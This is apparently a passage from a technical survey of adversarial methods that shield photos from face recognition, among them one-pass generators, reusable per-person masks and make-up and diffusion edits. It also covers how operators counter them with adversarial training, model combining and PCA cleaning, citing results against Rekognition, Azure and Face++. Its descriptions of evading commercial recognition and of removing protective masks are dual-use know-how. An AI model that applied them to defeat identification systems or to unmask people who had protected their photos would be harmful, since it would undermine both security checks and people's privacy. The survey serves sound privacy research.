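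ReFace, the attack by Hussain and colleagues, uses a one-pass generator, a network that takes in a face and outputs a perturbation for it:

δ(x) = ε · tanh(N(x))

The network N produces one number for each pixel value in the photo x. The tanh function squeezes that number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying the result by ε keeps every change within the perturbation bound. At the main setting of ε = 0.03, an output of 0.5 becomes a change of about 3.5 brightness steps, and an output of 5 becomes almost 7.65 steps, the maximum.

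Each round of training uses a batch of 32 faces. The generator outputs a perturbation for each face, and the surrogate models compute embeddings of the original and altered versions. The generator's score is the average distance between the two embeddings, minus an LPIPS penalty for visible change. If the distance were at its maximum, the embedding of every altered face would be at the opposite point of the sphere from the original's, far from those of the person's other photos.

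A backward pass then computes how to raise the score. PGD uses the result to change the pixels of one photo, which doesn't help with the next photo. ReFace's training uses it to change the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the generator gets slightly better at altering faces in general. After training, the surrogates are no longer needed, and altering a new photo takes one forward pass through the generator and no backward passes.

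Hussain and colleagues first used a U-net as the generator. This common type of network shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. It did much worse than 30-step PGD even on the photos it had trained on, which suggested that it was too simple to learn the task. Adding more layers at each size brought its success on the surrogate close to PGD's.

### Does training on many faces help transfer?

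On models not used in training, ReFace did better than PGD at the same perturbation bound. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to the variety of faces in training. PGD fits its changes to one photo, so it can rely on details of how the surrogate handles that photo. A generator uses the same weights for every face, so it has to learn patterns that work on many faces. Those patterns are more likely to work on other models too. This explanation is plausible, but Hussain and colleagues didn't test it by varying the number of training faces.

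Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found supporting evidence with a related tool, *AdvCloak*. They used a generator and a PGD-style search to each make one reusable mask per person from the same surrogate. Against a hidden ArcFace model, trained with the same method as the surrogate, the generator's masks protected 80.1% of photos and the search's masks 78.3%. The generator's advantage was much larger against MobileNet, a network of a different design to which transfer was harder, with 82.0% of photos protected compared with 57.7% for the search.

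The same paper found no such advantage for perturbations made separately for each photo. An older one-pass generator, AdvFaces, averaged 88.1% on six hidden models, while two search methods averaged 89.2% and 89.6%. One-pass generators can match a search on hidden models, but they don't always beat it.

ReFace worked much better with more surrogates. A generator trained against one surrogate reduced rank-1 accuracy on an unseen model of a different design from 78.5% to 43.5%. Training against six surrogates reduced it to 5.3%, although the six differed only in their random starting weights. With a generator, extra surrogates slow down only the training, whereas with PGD they slow down the work on every photo.

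### ReFace's timings

| Method | Time per photo, graphics card | Time per photo, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 30 steps | 3.73 s | 365.2 s |
| ReFace generator | 2.83 ms | 56.7 ms |
| Universal perturbation | 0.19 ms | 5.4 ms |

By these figures, the generator is about 1,300 times as fast as PGD on a graphics card and 6,400 times as fast on an ordinary processor. Both ratios are below the 10,000 that Hussain and colleagues state. The PGD time also appears to cover six surrogates together. With a single surrogate, PGD would take roughly 0.6 seconds on the graphics card, and the generator would be about 220 times as fast.

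Even at the lowest of these ratios, the generator removes the wait. It could alter 500 faces in 1.4 seconds on the graphics card or 28 seconds on the ordinary processor. PGD would need more than two days for the same faces. The generator could also process live video, at about 350 frames a second on the graphics card and 18 on the processor. These times don't include finding and cropping the face.

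### Results on Rekognition and Azure

For the commercial tests, Hussain and colleagues trained a generator against ten surrogates and kept ε at 0.03. In the identification test, Rekognition searched a gallery of 500 people with one photo each. In the verification test, each service compared 1,000 pairs of photos. Half the pairs showed the same person, and one photo in each pair was altered.

| Measure | Service | Original photos | Altered photos |
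|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 identification | Rekognition | 82.0% | 16.4% |
| Verification accuracy | Rekognition | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| Verification accuracy | Azure | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Same-person pairs accepted | Rekognition | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Same-person pairs accepted | Azure | 83.0% | 2.1% |

Azure's accuracy of 50.1% is about what a coin toss would score, because half the pairs match and half don't. A system that rejected every pair would score 50%, and Azure came close to doing that. It accepted only about 10 of the 500 same-person pairs and, judging by the figures, still correctly rejected about 98% of the different-person pairs. The share of same-person pairs accepted is therefore a better measure of the attack than accuracy.

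Chance accuracy is much lower in the identification test, where a random guess among 500 people would be right 0.2% of the time. Rekognition scored 16.4%, so it still recognised about 82 of the 500. In verification, it accepted almost a third of the same-person pairs at a match threshold of only 0.5, or 50 on Rekognition's scale, and it would have accepted fewer at a stricter threshold.

LowKey reduced Rekognition's rank-1 accuracy to 0.6%, but that doesn't show that it is a stronger attack than ReFace. LowKey altered the gallery images instead of the probe images. Unlike ReFace's gallery, LowKey's also held many photos of each person, which helps the service, and a million photos of other people, which makes mistakes more likely.

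Hussain and colleagues also submitted faces that were already cropped in the photo collections, and left face detection out of the attack. To use the generator on a holiday photo, somebody would have to find the face, shrink it to the network's input size, and enlarge the resulting perturbation to fit the photo. The service would then crop and shrink the face in its own way, which Parlayıcı and colleagues found can greatly weaken an attack. It isn't clear how much of ReFace's success depended on using pre-cropped faces.

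### Who can bear the cost of training?

ReFace's training used 500,000 rounds of 32 photos each, or 16 million image passes. Thirty-step PGD makes 30 passes per photo, so it could alter about 533,000 photos with the same number of passes. If each pass took the same computation in both methods, the total work would be equal. A training pass also runs the generator, so the true number of photos is probably somewhat higher.

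PGD would take 23 days to process 533,000 photos on one graphics card, at 3.73 seconds each. Training probably takes less time, because a card processes 32 photos together more efficiently than one at a time, but Hussain and colleagues don't report how long it took.

Training a generator would make no sense for one person with 500 photos, since PGD could process the album in about half an hour on the same card. Training saves time overall once roughly 1,070 people with albums of that size share the generator. A research group, an app developer or a social network could train one and give it to everyone else. Somebody who wants to alter photos in bulk could also train one.

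If a service changes its model and the perturbations stop working, the developer has to train the generator again, while a person using PGD can switch to a newer surrogate. Publishing a generator also lets the operators of recognition services download it and produce as many altered photos as they want for study.

### One pattern for everybody

A universal perturbation does not need the network. Hussain and colleagues made one by replacing N(x) in their formula with a fixed grid of numbers, trained in the same way. Applying it takes one addition per pixel value, which made it 15 times as fast as the generator on a graphics card and about 10 times as fast on an ordinary processor. It is also easy to share because it is an image file.

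A universal perturbation can't adapt to the face. A change that moves one person's embedding away from its original position may do little to another's, so the same success requires more distortion. Liu and colleagues measured the difference on photos of 500 people. For each person, the gallery held one unaltered photo among more than 10,000 others. They scaled all the perturbations to the same L2 norm. The last column gives the share of searches in which the closest match was somebody else, averaged over six hidden laboratory models.

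| Type of perturbation | Method | Time per person | Time per new photo | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New for each photo, by search | LowKey | – | 2.35 s | 89.6% |
| New for each photo, in one pass | AdvFaces | – | 0.01 s | 88.1% |
| One per person, by search | OPOM | 2.81 s | almost none | 71.2% |
| One per person, in one pass | AdvCloak | 0.05 s | almost none | 79.8% |
| One for everybody | GAP | none | almost none | 27.6% |

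(LowKey's time is far below the 32 seconds its makers measured, probably because this test used one surrogate and smaller images.)

The universal pattern was almost useless at this strength. Choosing between a new perturbation for each photo and one per person is harder. AdvFaces computes a new perturbation in 0.01 seconds per photo, and it gave 8 points more protection than the best reusable mask. Speed alone therefore doesn't justify reusable masks, but they also work without a neural network on the user's device, and people who rely on someone else's computer need to upload photos only once.

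More noise does help a universal pattern. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) tested GAP under a looser limit, 8 brightness steps with no restriction on the norm. GAP's protection with the same type of surrogate averaged 43%. OPOM's masks averaged 76.5%, only 5 points more than in the table.

### One mask per person

OPOM, short for "one person one mask", starts with about ten photos of the same person and looks for a single perturbation that protects them all. It maximises

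sum over the photos of D(F(xᵢ + δ), H), while every pixel value changes by at most ε

H represents the person's identity, and D is the distance from an altered photo's embedding to the nearest point of H. In the best version, H contains every weighted average of the person's known embeddings. If Ana had two photos with embeddings at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), H would be the line segment between them. Defining H this way stops the search from moving a photo away from its original only to bring it closer to another photo of the same person.

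Describing the identity more fully improved protection, but the person's average embedding worked nearly as well as the full set of weighted averages. With an ArcFace surrogate, protection averaged 71.1% when the search moved each photo away from its own original, 75.7% when it moved all the photos away from the person's average embedding, and 76.5% when it used the full set of weighted averages.

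The search takes 16 steps over ten photos, or 160 pairs of passes, less than half the number LowKey uses for a single photo. Zhong and Deng also made masks from web photos of Benedict Cumberbatch and applied them to frames of the television series *Sherlock*, where a separate search for every frame would be impractical. The mask tends to fail when a new photo differs greatly from the ones used to make it, for example because the head is turned, the lighting is unusual or something covers part of the face.

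AdvCloak replaces OPOM's search with a generator network. The network outputs a perturbation for each of the ten photos, and their average becomes the person's mask. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 separate faces and then on 3,000 people with 16 photos each, so that it would learn to make masks that suit all the photos of one person. Users can download the network and make the mask without uploading any photos.

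*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Chameleon, which instead spends more time making each person's mask. Applying the finished mask to a new photo takes 0.0076 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for the per-photo searches in the same test. Chow and colleagues don't say how long making a mask takes, but they went through 78 to 113 photos of each celebrity 50 times with two surrogates. That is 7,800 to 11,300 pairs of passes, about as many as LowKey needs for 20 to 28 photos. Few people will have 78 usable photos of themselves, though a smaller set might also work.

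Chow and colleagues chose the two surrogates by checking which models made different mistakes on ordinary photos. The most diverse pair gave 95% protection on six unseen models, compared with 63% for the least diverse pair. This check takes much less computation than Face-Off's method of trying an attack with every candidate surrogate.

FaceCloak, by Yahn and colleagues, needs only one real photo of a person. An image generator called Arc2Face produces eight synthetic photos of the same person with different poses, expressions and lighting. A ten-step search then makes one mask that works on all eight. On models not used in the search, masks made from synthetic photos protected people as well as masks made from eight real photos.

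| Tool | Real photos used per person | Largest pixel change | Test on commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM | 10 | 8 steps | Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ |
| AdvCloak | 10 | no fixed bound (limit on L2 norm) | the same four |
| Chameleon | 78–113 | 16 steps | none |
| FaceCloak | 1 | 8 steps, or 32 in chosen areas | none |

Yahn and colleagues report that FaceCloak protects better than the earlier masks, averaging 85.4% with ArcFace as the surrogate, against 79.8% for AdvCloak. Most of this advantage seems to come from extra noise. Over three surrogates, FaceCloak averaged 76.6% without its larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, slightly less than AdvCloak's 79%. Allowing changes of up to 32 steps in those areas raised its average to 85.8%. One of the six hidden models may also differ between the two papers, and leaving it out reduces FaceCloak's lead with ArcFace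 from 5.6 points to about 3.

Visibility differs too, even among masks with similar pixel limits. In Chow and colleagues' comparison, masked photos had an SSIM of 0.949 for Chameleon, 0.884 for OPOM and 0.961 for Fawkes. Chameleon's search penalizes lower SSIM, while OPOM's has only a pixel bound. Yahn and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.81 and an LPIPS of 0.13 for FaceCloak, but these figures are for a version that makes a new perturbation for each photo, with a bound of 12 steps outside the chosen areas.

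Reusable masks have had little testing on commercial services. Zhong and Deng compared pairs of photos of 50 people, with five test photos each, and found that average similarity scores fell significantly on all four services. Liu and colleagues used the same design with AdvCloak, and Microsoft's average score fell from 0.81 to 0.33. The new average is below Azure's default threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't show how many individual photos still matched. Chow and colleagues skipped commercial services because of approval requirements like Azure's. They expect people who build face databases without consent to use free published models instead.

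### What happens when a mask appears twice

OPOM's results assume that the gallery contains an unaltered photo. If a company later collects a masked photo and labels it correctly, a new photo with the same mask may match it, because the mask moves both embeddings in a similar direction, so they stay close together. Zhong and Deng tested this and tried to fix it by giving each person several different masks. The table shows protection against one hidden ArcFace model.

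| Masks per person | Gallery holds an unaltered photo | Gallery holds a masked photo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 81.4% |

With a single mask, protection fell from 78.0% to 20.1% once a masked photo was in the gallery. This matters for anyone who posts photos regularly, since their masked photos can end up both in galleries and in searches. Using five masks solved the problem but gave less protection against unaltered photos, because each mask had to move the embeddings away from both the real person and where the other masks put them.

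Reusing a mask also gives outsiders many copies of the same pattern. Suppose a mask changes a pixel value by 8 steps, while the fine detail in a person's photos varies by about 20 steps at that point. The detail hides the mask in any single photo, but averaging 100 aligned photos reduces the variation to about 2 steps and leaves the mask's contribution at 8. Someone who estimated the mask this way could subtract it from every photo.

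Chow and colleagues show how completely this would undo the protection. For one actress, recognition accuracy was 6.8% with the mask and 100% after the service removed it. Removing another person's mask left accuracy at 1.1%. The researchers present this reversibility as a feature, because users can give their mask to a service they trust. They argue that outsiders can't recreate a mask, because that would require the same original photos and random numbers.

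However, an outsider doesn't need an exact copy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, ran protected photos through three kinds of restoration network. Chameleon's protection fell to 70% with a network built for general image cleanup, 32% with one trained on unmatched sets of photos, and 22% with one trained on pairs of original and protected photos. Anyone who can run a protection tool on their own photos can make such pairs. Fawkes did even worse, at 10% to 23%, although it computes a new cloak for each photo, so avoiding reuse isn't enough to prevent removal.

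Their own tool, ARFP, is a one-pass generator that takes a photo and a secret key and runs in about 0.05 seconds. During training, it competes against a network that tries to restore the original photo. Training against this network raised protection after the strongest of the three restoration attacks from 24.5% to 91.2%. These tests used laboratory models and restoration networks that the researchers chose themselves, and ARFP has not been tested on a commercial service.

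## Replacing noise with make-up and other natural-looking edits

The attacks described so far try to keep the change to a photo small. Other methods make large changes but disguise them as something familiar, such as eye shadow, lipstick or a different facial expression. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues for making perturbations look natural, even if they are extensive and visible.

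Most of these methods look for an altered photo x′ that minimises

D(F(x′), F(target photo)) + λ · (penalty for looking unnatural)

F is one or more surrogate models, and D is the distance between two embeddings. The target photo shows another person, so the goal is impersonation. The formula doesn't bound the perturbation, so a pixel can change by any amount as long as the result still looks like an ordinary photo.

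### Make-up copied from another photo

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds only eye shadow. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. Here, one network redraws the area around the eyes, and the other tries to tell the result from photos of real eye make-up.

Pasting the new eye area into the photo would leave a visible edge, so Yin and colleagues penalize abrupt changes at the border and differences in style between the patch and the rest of the face. To improve transfer, they update the generator on all but one surrogate and check each update on the one left out. This raised success by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points over ordinary training on several surrogates.

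Hu and colleagues built AMT-GAN, which applies make-up to the whole face. It takes the user's photo and a reference photo of somebody wearing make-up, and is trained to match the colours of the lips, eyelids and skin to the reference. To keep everything else unchanged, training also runs the transfer in reverse, which should restore the original photo. The features that mislead face recognition also disrupt this reverse transfer, so Hu and colleagues added a network that removes them first. The finished photo shows the user wearing make-up, sometimes with slightly misaligned details or uneven eye shadow.

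### Make-up described in words

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) needs no reference photo, because the user types the make-up they want, such as "red lipstick with purple eyeshadows". The method rebuilds the user's photo with StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. It first finds a code that roughly reproduces the user's face, then adjusts the generator until the copy is nearly perfect.

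Next, a 50-step search changes the code. One term in its formula moves the face's embedding towards the target and away from the original. Another uses CLIP, a model that gives images and text embeddings in the same space:

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

ΔT is the change in CLIP's embedding from the word "face" to the description of the make-up, and ΔI is the change in embedding from the original photo to the altered one. The term is zero when both changes point in the same direction, so if the description mentions lipstick, the edit has to add lipstick to the photo.

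Two restrictions keep the person recognisable. The search changes only the part of the code that feeds StyleGAN's later layers, which control fine details such as make-up, and leaves the part for the early layers, which control pose and face shape, unchanged. A penalty also keeps the code close to its starting point.

### Edits made with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses one to edit the face itself instead of adding make-up. An encoder splits the photo into one code for the face's general features and another for the remaining detail. PGD then changes each number in the first code by at most a small amount, and the diffusion model turns both codes back into a photo.

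The viewer sees a slightly different expression, and sometimes a different face. In one example, the user's square face became heart-shaped, like the target's. Liu, Lau and Chellappa can reduce these changes by penalizing shifts in the outlines of the facial features, but at the strongest setting they tried, the attack's success rate against one laboratory model fell from 60.5% to 46.1%.

They also ran the same kind of search with a GAN instead of the diffusion model. On one photo collection, the attacks succeeded against three hidden models 17–41% of the time with the GAN and 38–62% with the diffusion model, which suggests that success depends heavily on the image generator.

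In *DiffAM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) return to make-up, but take the style from a reference photo because they find text too vague to specify its position and shade. They use a diffusion model to remove the make-up from the photo. The difference between the two versions' CLIP embeddings gives the direction for adding that style to another face. They then train a second diffusion model to move users' photos in that direction and towards the target person.

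To protect the background and facial features, Sun and colleagues add only a little noise to the photo before rebuilding it. Diffusion models determine layout and shape in the early steps and details such as make-up in the last ones, so a short rebuild leaves most of the face unchanged.

### More change, but more natural?

The table compares four of these methods with TIP-IM, a noise method from 2021. Success is the share of photos that passed for the target person, averaged over four hidden laboratory models and two photo collections. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features of a set of altered photos with those of real photos, and a lower score means the two sets are more alike.

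| Method | Visible change | Success | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | noise | 50.1% | 0.92 | 38.7 |
| Adv-Makeup | eye shadow | 14.7% | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| AMT-GAN | make-up on the whole face | 52.8% | 0.79 | 34.4 |
| CLIP2Protect | make-up described in words | 64.9% | 0.60 | 37.1 |
| DiffAM | make-up on the whole face | 77.9% | 0.89 | 26.1 |

AMT-GAN changes the photo much more than TIP-IM does. Its PSNR of 19.5 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 27 brightness steps per pixel value, compared with fewer than 6 for TIP-IM. Yet AMT-GAN has a better FID, and Hu and colleagues take this as support for making changes look natural instead of keeping them small. An ordinary make-up transfer program, not designed to fool face recognition, had a PSNR of 18.1 decibels, so most of AMT-GAN's pixel change probably comes from the make-up.

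FID is a poor measure of whether a person still looks like themselves. If a program replaced every face in a collection with a realistic stranger's, the collection could still score well. Scores also vary between papers. Sun and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.60 and an FID of 37.1 for CLIP2Protect, while the original CLIP2Protect paper reports 0.75 and 26.6.

The success rates depend on a loose match threshold that accepts 1 in 100 pairs of different people. They would be lower at Azure's much stricter default.

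### Similarity scores from commercial services

Tests on commercial services usually compare an altered photo with a photo of the target person and record the service's similarity score, from 0 to 100. A higher score counts as better protection. The table gives average scores, with two scores where a paper reports separate results for its two photo collections.

| Photos | Face++ | Aliyun | Tencent |
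|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33 and 31 | – | – |
| AMT-GAN | 65 | 54 | – |
| CLIP2Protect | 67 and 74 | – | 41 and 46 |
| DiffProtect | 63 and 58 | – | – |
| DiffAM | about 70 | about 50 | 48 and 39 |

The scores for unaltered photos come from Shamshad and colleagues. They altered 100 randomly chosen faces for their Face++ test, and Sun and colleagues used 100 photos from each collection. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) reports a larger test, with 1,000 altered photos per collection on Face++, Baidu and Aliyun, but it also relies on average similarity to a target.

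The methods clearly make photos look more like the target to these services, but it is less clear whether a typical photo would pass for the target. Every Face++ average in the table is below the threshold of 74 that Wang and colleagues used for Face++ in the test described earlier. The averages also don't show how many individual photos crossed the threshold.

For someone who wants to avoid being found, it matters more whether an edited photo still matches their own photos. In Wang and colleagues' test, most photos edited with AMT-GAN still matched the originals, although a searcher would rarely have the same photo without make-up.

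Successful impersonation can even cause two photos of the same person to match, as with the reused masks in the previous section. If two of Ana's photos have embeddings close to Ben's, those embeddings must also be fairly close to each other. Shamshad and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier make-up methods, which aimed at impersonation even though users don't want their photos from different sites to match one another.

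A low similarity to one's own photo would be better evidence, but it still describes only one pair of photos. A person who scores below a threshold can still rank high in a search that doesn't use a threshold. Suppose make-up lowers Ana's score against her gallery photo to 60, and forty strangers in a gallery of a million people score higher. She ranks 41st, so somebody who reviews fifty candidates will still find her. Regardless of the scores, the search has failed if the person is missing from the top fifty in a gallery that large.

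Shamshad and colleagues tested CLIP2Protect with a gallery, but the gallery was small and they used only laboratory models. The gallery held one photo each of 500 people, plus the four target photos for the impersonation test. The closest match was the wrong person for 82.2% of the altered photos, but the right person was missing from the top five for only 58.5%. Someone who checked all five faces would have found the right person for the other 41.5%. TIP-IM's noise was almost as effective, at 77.8% and 54.9%.

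Even make-up that has not been optimised can reduce recognition. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), volunteers wore real make-up in front of a camera. The system identified them in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with make-up designed to mislead it. The design accounted for most of the drop, but a study that compares altered photos only with bare-faced ones will overstate the design's effect, because some of the drop would occur with any make-up.

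### The delay returns

Shamshad and colleagues report that CLIP2Protect takes about 70 seconds for a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. Fitting the generator to the photo takes about 50 seconds, and the search takes about 20. At that speed, an album of 500 photos would take 9.7 hours, more than twice as long as LowKey needed on a consumer card.

AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photo because its generator needs only one pass. But it is trained for a single target, and switching to another takes around 13 hours of retraining. A person choosing a new target would save time overall only after about 680 photos. A developer could train AMT-GAN once and share it, but then it would move everybody's photos towards the same target.

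DiffProtect can aim at any target without retraining, but it must do its computation separately for each photo. A full rebuild of the photo takes 100 denoising steps, so repeating it in each of the 50 search rounds would take 5,000. Liu, Lau and Chellappa instead use a rough five-step rebuild during the search. With 100 steps to encode the photo and 100 to produce the final version, the total is about 450.

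A faster version uses one step per round, about 250 in total, and takes half the time. Its photos look about as natural, but its success rates on hidden models are 6 to 11 percentage points lower. Shortening LowKey's computation also weakens its attack somewhat.

DiffAM does more of its computation in advance. Sun and colleagues trained the make-up model on 200 photos, in six passes, on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090). A new photo then takes 20 steps to convert into noise and 6 to rebuild. Training fixes the reference style and the target, so changing either would presumably mean training again.

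Yahn and colleagues object that running a large image generator for every new photo may take too much computation for an average user. Their FaceCloak also uses an image generator, but only once per person, to make the reusable mask described in the previous section.

### Make-up that people don't want

An edited photo can look natural and still be one its owner would never post. Yahn and colleagues point out that make-up edits are often highly visible and may be unwelcome to people who don't wear make-up. Many people who do wear it would not want purple eye shadow in a professional headshot. Friends may also notice that someone looks different, even if a stranger sees nothing odd.

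The problem is worse for men. Hu and colleagues found that AMT-GAN gave better protection and better-looking results on photos of women, which they attribute to an imbalance in the make-up photos used for training. Sun and colleagues report that DiffAM also works on men's photos, but a man may not want lipstick in his photo even if it looks realistic.

Rebuilding the photo can alter the face even without make-up. In one of Shamshad and colleagues' examples, Face++ gave StyleGAN's first reconstruction a similarity score of only 62 to the original, before any attempt to mislead the service. After they adjusted the generator, the score rose to 99. A tool that skips this adjustment might avoid a match simply because its reconstruction looks like a different person.

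One way to make an edit less visible is to confine it to a small area. Adv-Makeup changes only the eye area and has by far the best image quality scores, but the lowest success rate. In Shamshad and colleagues' test, its photos scored 28 and 27 for similarity to the target on Face++, lower than unaltered photos.

CLIP2Protect can adjust the trade-off between image quality and attack success by changing the weight of the penalty that keeps the latent code near its starting point. The table shows how this weight affects FID and success in laboratory tests.

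| Weight of the penalty | FID (lower looks more natural) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.05 | 25.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.01 (standard) | 27.8 | 76.2% |
| 0.005 | 30.1 | 83.8% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 93.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 improved FID by only 2.6 but lowered success by almost 19 percentage points. Reducing LowKey's noise similarly weakened its protection, so natural-looking edits involve the same trade-off between appearance and protection.

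Another approach is to hide the change in an edit that people already like. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested photo filters that do this. In training, a network learns to imitate a familiar filter while also misleading a recognition model. Users don't have to wear make-up, but the versions in the user study gave little protection against a recognition model that wasn't used in training.

Liu, Lau and Chellappa recommend tightly limiting DiffProtect's changes, citing a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A small change of expression is probably easier to accept than heavy make-up, but it may still bother the person in the photo, who knows what their real expression was.

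### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly builds on diffusion models. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) presents DiffAIM, which steers the denoising steps towards another person's identity and uses a penalty to preserve the structure of the face. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) guides a diffusion model with written descriptions of make-up. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) changes the emotion on the face instead, which avoids the objection to make-up but may misrepresent the person's mood. *DiffAttack* (2026) uses latent diffusion, which generally needs less computation because it works on a compressed version of the image rather than on every pixel.

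It remains unclear whether any method from these two years is both fast and inconspicuous against a current commercial service. To find out, researchers would have to time the method, ask people whether they would post the edited photos, and search for those photos in a large gallery on the service.

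## What defenders can do and what it costs them

The operator of a face recognition system can train its model on altered photos, clean every photo before recognition, check photos for signs of alteration, or replace the model. These responses reduce accuracy, use more computing power or take staff time. These drawbacks often apply to every photo, even if attackers have altered only a few.

### Training on altered photos

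An operator can protect the hidden model with adversarial training, the method that Shan and colleagues used to strengthen Fawkes' surrogate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a version of FaceNet twice on 23,435 photos of 50 people from the VGGFace2 collection, once with only ordinary photos and once with an equal mixture of ordinary photos and photos altered with an amplified Carlini–Wagner attack. Training on the mixture raised accuracy on altered VGGFace2 photos from 41.49% to 48.59%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos in every collection they tried.

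| Unaltered photos from | Identification, ordinary training | Identification, adversarial training | Verification, ordinary training | Verification, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 60.13% | 48.22% | 83.6% | 71.8% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 52.57% | 38.00% | 79.9% | 74.4% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 82.29% | 80.41% | 85.7% | 81.7% |

On VGGFace2, the model ended up about equally accurate on altered and unaltered photos, mostly because its accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points on unaltered photos while rising by 7.1 on altered ones. If every photo counts equally, this change raises overall accuracy only when more than about 63% of photos are altered. An ordinary service is unlikely to receive that many altered photos.

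A commercial provider might lose less accuracy. This network learned from only 50 people, and even with ordinary training it identified the right person in just 60% of unaltered VGGFace2 photos.

An operator who only wants to defeat one published tool has an easier task. The perturbation in a photo can't change once the photo is posted, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the attack adapts as the model improves. To counter Fawkes and LowKey, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of half the people in FaceScrub through the tools, then trained an existing recognition network further on both the original and altered versions. They only needed to be able to run the tools, not to know how they worked.

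Before this training, the network misidentified 55–77% of new, unaltered photos of people who had protected all their posted photos, compared with 8% for people who had used no tool. After the training, people who used the tools were no harder to recognise than the average person.

Some of this training could happen by accident. Many people have both altered and unaltered photos online, perhaps because they forgot to alter some or a friend posted an unaltered one. A model trained on both learns to ignore the perturbation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that friends who tag a face on a social network also supply the correct name, which the site can use to fix its mistakes.

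However, training on one attack may do little against another. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, trained ArcFace on one attack and tested it on photos altered with a different one. With the match threshold set to accept 1 in 100 pairs of different people, the training raised the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted from 3.4% to only 5.2%.

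### Combining two models

An operator can avoid much of the loss of accuracy on ordinary photos by keeping the accurate model and adding a more robust one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried two ways of combining MagFace with either their specially trained network or their CLIP-based model.

In the first, both models search the gallery and each returns its best match. A police officer looking for a suspect can easily check two faces. On unaltered photos, MagFace's first choice was right 96.6% of the time, and adding its second choice raised that only to 96.8%. Adding the robust model's first choice helped much more, because the two models make different mistakes.

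The second arrangement needs no human. The system runs MagFace first and uses the robust model only if the closest match isn't close enough. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered photos went through both models. The system was at least as accurate on unaltered photos as MagFace alone, and it still resisted the tools. An attacker could try to produce a confident wrong match so that the robust model never runs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that this could start a short arms race but argue that the attacker would lose.

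Because so few photos go through both models, the extra computation per search is small. The gallery is a larger burden because the two models' embeddings aren't comparable, so the operator needs a second embedding of every stored photo.

### Cleaning photos before recognition

A cleaning step tries to remove the perturbation without changing the recognition model. Blurring, the simplest version, averages out fine changes, as resizing does. It takes very little computation, but it also removes fine detail from the face and fails against perturbations designed to survive it, such as LowKey's.

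Ren and colleagues developed a more selective method called perturbation inactivation. It builds on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a set of patterns that describe how the faces in a collection differ from the average face. Adding the right amount of each pattern to the average face rebuilds a particular photo. If the system uses only some of the patterns, it gets a cleaned version:

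cleaned photo = m + BBᵀ(x − m)

Here x is the incoming photo, m is the average face, and B contains the chosen patterns. Multiplying by Bᵀ measures how much of each pattern the photo contains. Multiplying by B then adds the patterns together in those amounts, so the result leaves out anything they can't describe.

Suppose a photo has only two pixels, which differ from the average face by 10 and 2 brightness steps. If the system keeps only the pattern that changes the first pixel, the cleaned photo differs from the average by 10 and 0. This removes any change an attacker made to the second pixel, along with the real detail there, but leaves any change to the first pixel.

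Keeping fewer patterns removes more of the perturbation but also more of the face. Ordinary PCA keeps the same patterns for every photo, but Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to choose from 2,500 patterns for each one. They gave it photos with random noise and rewarded it for reproducing the clean originals with few patterns. They didn't train the network on any attack, so it can't overfit to a particular one.

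The table shows the results with ArcFace and a PGD attack. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects same-person pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different-person pairs. It can approach 100% here because the attack pushed photos of the same person apart and pulled photos of different people together.

| Cleaning method | Error, unaltered photos | Error, attacker unaware of the cleaning | Error, attacker aware of it |
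|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 99.71% | 99.71% |
| PCA, 200 fixed patterns | 9.06% | 22.93% | 93.18% |
| PCA, 2,000 fixed patterns | 0.53% | 93.45% | 99.03% |
| Patterns chosen for each photo | 1.95% | 29.77% | 63.32% |

Choosing patterns for each photo gave a much better compromise than using either fixed set, but errors on unaltered photos still more than quadrupled. The defence was also far weaker against attackers who included the cleaning step in their search, as LowKey does with blurring. The error rate reached 88.37% when such an attacker ran PGD for 100 steps, so extra computing time helps the attacker against this defence.

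Adding more noise also helps an attacker overcome cleaning. Ren and colleagues tested a one-step attack that took the cleaning into account, and measured its strength as the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the photo. The attack defeated 14% of same-person matches at a strength of 0.04, 56% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.2.

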